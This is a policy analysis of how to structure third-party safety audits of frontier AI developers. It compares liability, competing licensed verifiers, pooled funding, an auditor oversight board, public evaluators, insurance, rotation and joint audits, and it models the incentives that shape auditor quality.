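Suppose an assurer charges $1 million for an audit. A careful audit costs the assurer $800,000, and a careless one costs $500,000. A careful audit has a 0.1% chance of missing a flaw that causes a $1 billion loss, and a careless one has a 0.2% chance. Care costs an extra $300,000 and reduces the expected loss by $1 million (0.1% of $1 billion), so it is worthwhile for society.

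If the assurer's contract and the courts limit its liability to its fee, a careful audit reduces its expected liability by 0.1% × $1 million, or $1,000. An assurer that thought only about money would do the careless audit. Reputation and professional pride are reasons to be careful, but legal liability adds almost nothing to them.

Making the assurer liable for the whole $1 billion may not help, because it can't pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If the assurer has $20 million, care saves it an expected $20,000, far less than the extra $300,000 that care costs. Care becomes profitable only for an assurer with at least $300 million to lose. The table shows the lowest price that would cover each assurer's costs and expected liability.

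| Assurer | Cheaper choice | Cost of audit | Expected liability | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has $20 million | Careless audit | $500,000 | $40,000 | $540,000 |
| Has more than $1 billion | Careful audit | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,800,000 |

Full liability alone can move business towards the assurers least able to pay damages, because a developer that wants the cheapest acceptable report will choose an assurer with fewer assets. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring every assurer to prove that it can cover the loss, through insurance or its own assets. But smaller assurers would then have to buy very expensive insurance or leave the market, and the few that remained could raise their prices.

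Non-profit evaluators would find it particularly hard to cover a large claim. METR's recent $71 million in commitments would cover about 7% of a $1 billion loss, and it receives no fees from developers that it could use to build a reserve. Accenture could survive a claim of that size, so full liability would favour large consultancies over some of the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models.

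Claims over a faulty assurance could bankrupt even a large assurer. If all of the estimated 300,000 people with PIP breast implants had won the €40,000 that Schmitt asked for, TÜV would have owed €12 billion, several times the yearly revenue of its group. An AI assurer that uses one method for ten developers could miss the same flaw in all ten systems and face ten $1 billion claims at once. Such losses are hard to insure because insurers can't rely on premiums from nine sound audits to pay for one bad one.

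## Proposals for reducing the risks, and what they cost

Making assurers fully liable would give them a reason to be careful, but it could leave only the largest firms in business. Most other remedies also reduce one risk but increase another, and some work only when combined with others.

### Competition among licensed assurers

Gillian Hadfield's idea of competing private regulators has several versions. According to an essay by law professor Gabriel Weil for AI Frontiers, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. In Fathom's version, a government sets goals for safety and acceptable risk and authorises several independent verification organisations (IVOs), and developers may then volunteer for certification. Hadfield and Freedman want several IVOs to compete for licences on each safety claim. The government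 could cancel a licence if the IVO lost its independence or new technology made its methods obsolete.

More assurers would reduce dependence, because clients of a failed assurer could switch to another. A developer would also find it harder to capture ten assurers than two, but it wouldn't need to capture all ten if it could hire the most lenient one. Studies of credit ratings have reached different conclusions about whether competition generally lowers standards, but clients can shop for favorable opinions whenever honest assessors sometimes disagree and clients choose their own assessor.

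Supporters reply that licensing would keep independent verification organizations (IVOs) strict. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities. But under Fathom's proposal, IVOs also develop the technical criteria they apply, so a developer could choose an IVO for its easy test as well as for its lenient examiners. The government could set a minimum test if it had the expertise to write one.

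Weil objects that a government able to police IVOs would hardly need them. This is slightly overstated, because a government that checks IVOs by repeating one assessment in ten needs far fewer staff than one that does all ten itself, although those staff must still be able to do a whole assessment.

A voluntary scheme also has to give developers a reason to join. Hadfield and Freedman mention an Ohio bill under which courts would presume that a developer verified by a licensed IVO had taken reasonable care, unless evidence showed otherwise. That would attract developers, but it would also give a private verifier's opinion more legal force and make it harder for injured people to win damages. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York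 City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Competition may also be hard to sustain at the frontier, because a handful of clients can't support many specialised assurers, however many licences a government offers. The FRONTIER Act would apply to a "handful of companies", according to one of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

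### Assigned assurers and pooled payment

Opinion shopping would end if developers no longer chose their own auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay assessors in place of the companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry body that collects a levy. They recommend none of these because there is little evidence about which works, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. In December 2026, the six companies that signed the White House accord were still choosing their own auditors.

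The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors is the best evidence for assigning assurers to developers and paying them from a common fund, although it tested several changes at once. Assignment could also reduce dependence on a few suppliers, because the fund could give a new assurer its first contract when a developer worried about its own reputation might not.

A lottery works well when assurers are interchangeable, as they roughly were when measuring chimney gases. A team that specialises in cybersecurity can't replace one that tests for biological risk, so someone has to match assurers to jobs. Assurers would then have a reason to please whoever does the matching instead of the developer. The fund could limit this by publishing its criteria and drawing lots among qualified candidates, but with only two or three candidates the criteria would largely decide the result.

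Developers object that an assigned assurer might also work for their rivals and leak secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean teams" from mergers, in which people who see confidential files can't take part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. This protects secrets but requires more experts, who are already scarce.

### What to pay auditors for

A fund would still have to decide what to reward. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) uses game theory to show how paying auditors for each violation they find could fail, even though it seems efficient.

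In this model, every AI company must have an auditor, and the government can't tell good auditors from poor ones in advance. In the main example, good auditors detect unsafe behaviour 60% of the time and poor ones never do. Being good costs an auditor one unit of profit. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before deciding how to behave. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when they have a good auditor. Unsafe companies develop AI faster and may reach the market first, but a company that an auditor catches must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

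The government can offer a bounty of 1.2 units for catching unsafe behaviour. Or it can pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back from those that let unsafe behaviour through. The table shows what an auditor earns under each scheme, after subtracting the cost of auditing well.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Refundable payment, good auditor | Refundable payment, poor auditor |
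|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The middle row matters most. Good auditors deter unsafe behaviour so well that they find nothing to report and never earn the bounty, so they stop investing in quality and companies become unsafe again. With the refundable payment, a good auditor earns 0.2 and a poor one earns nothing, which gives auditors a reason to invest in quality. This holds whenever the payment exceeds the extra cost of doing good audits.

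Bova simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. The refundable payment led many auditors to become good. Not all did, partly because a poor auditor earns more than a good one once companies are always safe, as the top row shows. The bounty had almost no effect on quality, and making even a fifth of the payment a bounty destabilised the system. Bova adds that a reputation system can act as a bounty if auditors win future work mainly by exposing companies. That could apply to non-profit evaluators whose most alarming reports attract the most attention and donations.

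The model's weak point is its assumption that the government always discovers what a poor auditor missed. Suppose it discovers only a fraction *d* of those misses. A poor auditor whose client is unsafe then keeps the payment *g* with probability 1 − *d*, while a good auditor always keeps it but pays one unit for quality. Being good pays only if

d × g > 1

If the payment is 1.2 times the extra cost of a good audit, the government must discover more than 83% of misses. If it discovers only one in ten, the payment must be more than ten times that extra cost. For a rare catastrophe, the chance of discovering a miss may be close to zero unless the government repeats audits or plants flaws to see who finds them.

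Reducing the number of auditors from 50 to 10 made no difference in the simulation. This is weak evidence that concentration is harmless, because the model leaves out auditors' competition for clients and collusion with them. Bova expects that including competition would make good auditors rarer when there are few auditors. Reducing the number of AI companies to 10 weakened the refundable payment, and there are fewer than 10 companies at the frontier.

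### An oversight board for auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American financial auditors. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve its standards, but the non-profit could pay staff more than a government does, which would help it hire experts. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

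Their separate accreditation scheme would start with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. Graduate students and other academics could qualify and work on audits part-time. The field needs them because, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety evaluation in specialised organisations.

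A board could reduce conflicts of interest by enforcing rules that auditors now write and apply for themselves, but developers, auditors or a single government could gain influence over it. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend varied funding, many board members from outside both industries, and letting several governments appoint and remove members. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Fathom and AIUC, and the board would presumably supervise some of these organisations. Their willingness to accept inspection counts in the proposal's favour, but established evaluators could also benefit from a standard that newcomers struggle to meet.

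Accreditation risks increasing concentration, as it did when the EU made its medical device certifiers reapply. The proposal would partly offset this by letting unaccredited specialists work on audits in limited roles. Common standards also make auditors more likely to miss the same problems. Repeat audits could catch some of these errors, but they would require the same scarce experts. If the board repeated one audit in five, and each repeat took as long as the original, a sixth of all audit work would be spent on repeats.

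*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an industry body that would itself test advanced models before release. The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a US-led body similar to FINRA, the brokers' regulator. With a single tester, developers could not shop around for a favourable opinion, and results would be comparable. But if the developers set up the body and paid for it, they would have only one organisation to influence, and there would be no rival tester to notice if they did. Government supervision could help, provided the supervisors could repeat some of the tests.

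### Public evaluators

A government could do the most sensitive tests itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Public bodies did more of the work where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Aviation regulators, for instance, helped develop audits, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors did most of this work under government supervision.

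Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could audit governance and security, and run tests that require only ordinary access to the model. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, whom it could pay partly from industry fees.

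The study describes how governments divide the work, but not how well each arrangement performs. Aviation ranks high for public involvement, yet the FAA still lost the ability to check some of Boeing's work. A country that copied aviation's arrangement would also need to keep its public staff doing difficult technical work.

The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build such a team. According to Brundage and colleagues, it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and it publishes more about its methods and findings than most public evaluators. It doesn't depend on fees from the developers it tests, but it needs their cooperation to see unreleased models. It has also worked with Anthropic on running tests inside secure hardware, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. So far they have done this only with small models that are not in commercial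 use.

Money may be a bigger obstacle than skill for public evaluators. Anthropic expects to spend about $200 million a year on its work with Accenture alone, more than twice the British institute's funding. The industry fees proposed by Stein and colleagues could narrow the gap. Politicians can also cut a public evaluator's budget or tell it which risks to ignore. In many countries, an injured person would find it hard to sue a public body for a careless assessment.

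Bova's model compares private auditors with a public regulator that is equally good at detecting unsafe behaviour. The regulator did better wherever society wanted companies to be safe, because it never cut back on quality to save money. But it slowed companies down even when the risk was too small to justify it, whereas private auditors mostly stopped investing in those cases. The public option should therefore appeal more to a government that believes frontier risks are large than to one that thinks they are probably small.

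### Compulsory liability insurance

Weil's alternative to competing IVOs is to make developers insure against the harm they cause. An insurer could hire the same evaluators as an IVO, but it would lose money if they judged a model too favourably. It could also charge more when a model was hard to evaluate, and refuse to renew the policy until the developer fixed a problem. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

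One encouraging precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products and began in 1894 with money from fire insurers that wanted honest tests. Manufacturers now pay for those tests, but Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt. Frontier AI could injure people who never bought it, so customers have less reason to insist on strict tests.

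In the earlier example of a $1 billion loss, a careful audit was worth its extra cost only to someone with at least $300 million at stake. An insurer covering the full loss would insist on a careful audit, but one covering only $100 million would not, so the legal minimum for coverage matters a great deal.

Insurers would also have to know which audits were careful. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers can't see which models their clients use, how clients manage them, or whether clients have the safeguards they describe. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such things. An August 2026 commentary in Fortune argues that insurers lack a trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risk and that independent verification would let a market develop. Insurance would therefore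 change who pays the assurer and what happens after a mistake, but insurers would still need assurers, probably the same few.

Competition between insurers could bring back a form of opinion shopping. If three insurers estimate a developer's risk honestly but imperfectly, and the developer takes the cheapest quote, the winner will tend to be the insurer that underestimated the risk most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Unlike a rating agency, the insurer pays for its error, so it will learn to charge more after some losses, but it can't learn this way from a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

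Insurers could also all make the same mistake if they rely on the same risk model. Property insurers already depend on a few suppliers of hurricane and earthquake models. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* points out that nobody has a sophisticated risk model for frontier AI. If one firm builds the first convincing one, most insurers may buy it, and a faulty assumption in it would then affect all their premiums.

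The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If cover were compulsory and only two insurers offered it, they could effectively decide who develops frontier AI. Weil accepts that a developer might have to change direction because it can't afford the premium. That is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger, but a high premium could also reflect a lack of competition among insurers.

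Having few insurers has one advantage, which the Institute for Law & AI explains with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers most of the street gains more from fire prevention than any one homeowner does. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) goes further and proposes a mutual insurer, funded by frontier developers, that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. If six members shared losses equally and one caused $6 billion of damage, the other five would pay $5 billion of it, which would give members a good reason to watch one another. They would have much less reason to worry about harm for which no court would make them pay. Dattani's company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), could benefit if developers turn to insurance.

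Insurance is weakest against the largest losses. If the flaw in the example could cause $100 billion of damage, a careful audit that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $100 million to society, but an insurer with $1 billion to lose would still gain only $1 million. Weil concedes that insurers would have no more at stake in such cases than a paid auditor does, and puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion to show how large a disaster can be. Insurers would therefore have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and the government would monitor the risks that premiums don't cover.

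Other proposals try to find more money for these losses:

- *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme ones.
- Trout (2024) would have developers pay into a public insurance programme for each large training run, with a fee based on computing power.
- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would receive regular payments from a developer and put up money that they could lose if a defined disaster occurred.

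All three proposals could help victims, but they do less to make anyone careful. A fee based only on computing power would cost a careful developer as much as a reckless one, and an insurer that can pass extreme losses to taxpayers has less reason to prevent them. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests a cheaper option, which is for the federal government to make insurers price severe AI disasters, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Large differences between insurers' prices would at least show how uncertain the estimates are.

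Insurance also pays only when the developer is legally liable. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's SB 53 of 2025 moved away from the liability rules in an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends copying nuclear power, where only the plant's operator is liable for an accident, up to a limit and whether or not it was careless. Victims would then know whom to sue and would have an insurer to pay them. But they couldn't sue a careless assurer, so the assurer would need another reason to take care.

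### Rules on who assesses, for how long and by what method

Separating advice from assessment is the least controversial change, but it prevents assurers that have advised a developer from assessing it, when there are already few to choose from. Evaluators could divide the work so that some advise a developer and others assess it, though each would then know less about the company. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid relying too heavily on any one client, but they recognise that the usual limits of 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may be too strict for frontier AI. An assurer with six equal clients and no other work would exceed both limits.

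Rotation is already common in financial audit. EU law generally requires listed companies to change auditor after 10 years, or up to 20 if they invite new bids and 24 if they have joint auditors. A new assurer has fewer friends at the developer and may notice what the last one missed, but it has to spend months learning how the developer works. Rotation is less useful when only two assurers qualify, because they would swap clients, and each would know that the other would soon inspect its work, so both might prefer to be lenient.

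In a joint audit, two firms examine the same company and sign one opinion. France requires this of companies that publish group accounts. If one firm collapses, the other already knows the client, and pairing a large firm with a small one gives the small firm experience it could not otherwise get. But each firm may leave difficult work to the other, and the client pays for some duplication. A joint opinion can also hide disagreement. The AI Evaluator Forum avoids this by asking developers to let their evaluators publish disagreements.

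Two firms can still miss the same flaws. In the earlier example, two assurers that each missed a flaw 20% of the time both missed it 12% of the time, because their misses were correlated. Replacing one of them with an assurer that misses the flaw 40% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, reduces this to 8%. A regulator could therefore do better by requiring the second assurer to use a different method, even a less accurate one. For example, one assurer could run automated tests while the other interviewed staff and read incident reports. The drawback is more false alarms. If each assurer wrongly raises an alarm 10% of the time, two independent ones will raise at least one false alarm in 19% of cases, and someone has to decide which assurer to believe when they disagree.

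Portable records would make any assurer easier to replace or check. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their procedures, evidence and reasoning so that another auditor with the same access could repeat the work. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) adds that oversight begins too late unless companies make records as events happen. Such records could also help an injured person prove what an assurer knew. Because thieves would also value them, a sensible arrangement might keep the records on the developer's premises but give the regulator a legal right to pass them to the next assurer.

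Open test tools also reduce dependence, although their users share any undiscovered faults. The software can be open while the test questions stay secret. Brundage and colleagues also suggest hiding distinctive "canary" data among the questions, which could later reveal whether a developer had trained a model on them. They want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level if those conditions change significantly. This would help with faults that a developer introduces after the assessment, but models change so often that auditors would need automatic monitoring to keep up.

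### How the remedies compare

The table shows the likely effect of each remedy on six risks. "Mixed" means the effect depends on the details, and a dash means little direct effect. Only the first entry for assigned assurers has support from a randomised experiment, the Gujarat one. All the other entries rely on precedents and reasoning.

| Remedy | Conflict of interest | Capture | Shared blind spots | Dependence | Liability gap | Required reliance |
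|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed assurers | Higher | Mixed | Mixed | Lower | Mixed | Higher |
| Assigned assurers, pooled payment | Lower | Mixed | – | Lower | – | – |
| Oversight board with accreditation | Lower | Mixed | Mixed | Higher | – | Higher |
| Public evaluator for sensitive tests | Lower | Mixed | Mixed | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Compulsory insurance | Lower | Mixed | Higher | Higher | Lower | Higher |
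| Separating advice from assessment | Lower | Lower | – | Higher | – | – |
| Rotation | Lower | Lower | Lower | Mixed | – | – |
| Joint audits | Mixed | Lower | Mixed | Lower | – | – |
| Second assessor, different method | – | – | Lower | – | – | – |
| Portable records, open tools | – | Lower | Mixed | Lower | Lower | – |

Insurance is the only remedy that brings much new money into assurance, but it is also one of the most likely to concentrate the assurance market. The rules in the last four rows of the table have less harmful side effects, but rotation and joint audits only work if there are enough qualified assurers.

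### More assurers, fewer, or a public one

Hadfield, Ball and Fathom think that competition among many assurers will produce better methods than any one organisation could. Hassabis's proposal points towards one specialised body under government supervision. Stein and colleagues would involve public bodies directly in the most dangerous tests and leave much of the rest to private firms. Brundage and colleagues favour many private auditors under a single board. These positions partly reflect different views of markets and governments, but also depend on facts that nobody has established.

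The best choice among these proposals depends partly on how often bad assessments would be discovered. If a regulator can find most of them by repeating a sample, the threat of losing a licence could keep many competing assurers honest. If it would miss most of them, each new assurer mainly gives developers another chance of a lenient report, and a public or assigned evaluator looks better. A government could measure the detection rate by having separate teams repeat perhaps 20 audits with full access.

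Tests with planted flaws could help to show whether new assurers find flaws that existing ones miss. If they mostly don't, opening the market would help reduce dependence on a few firms but do little about shared blind spots.

The number of independent assurers the field can support also depends on how large a competent team has to be. If 300 people worldwide can do this work and a thorough assessment needs a team of 25, there could be 12 assurers. If it needs 100, there could be only three, and the choice would be between supervising them closely and employing the same people in the public sector. Six METR staff have produced useful findings at Anthropic, but Maurice Chiodo's rule of one auditor for every role on the development team would require far more people.

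The case for insurance depends on how much of the expected harm comes from losses that insurers could pay. If most of it comes from fraud, faulty software and ordinary cyberattacks, private insurers could pay for most of the necessary checking and learn from their mistakes. But premiums would reflect little of the risk of disasters that would bankrupt every insurer, so a government would have to judge that risk directly if it made up most of the expected harm.
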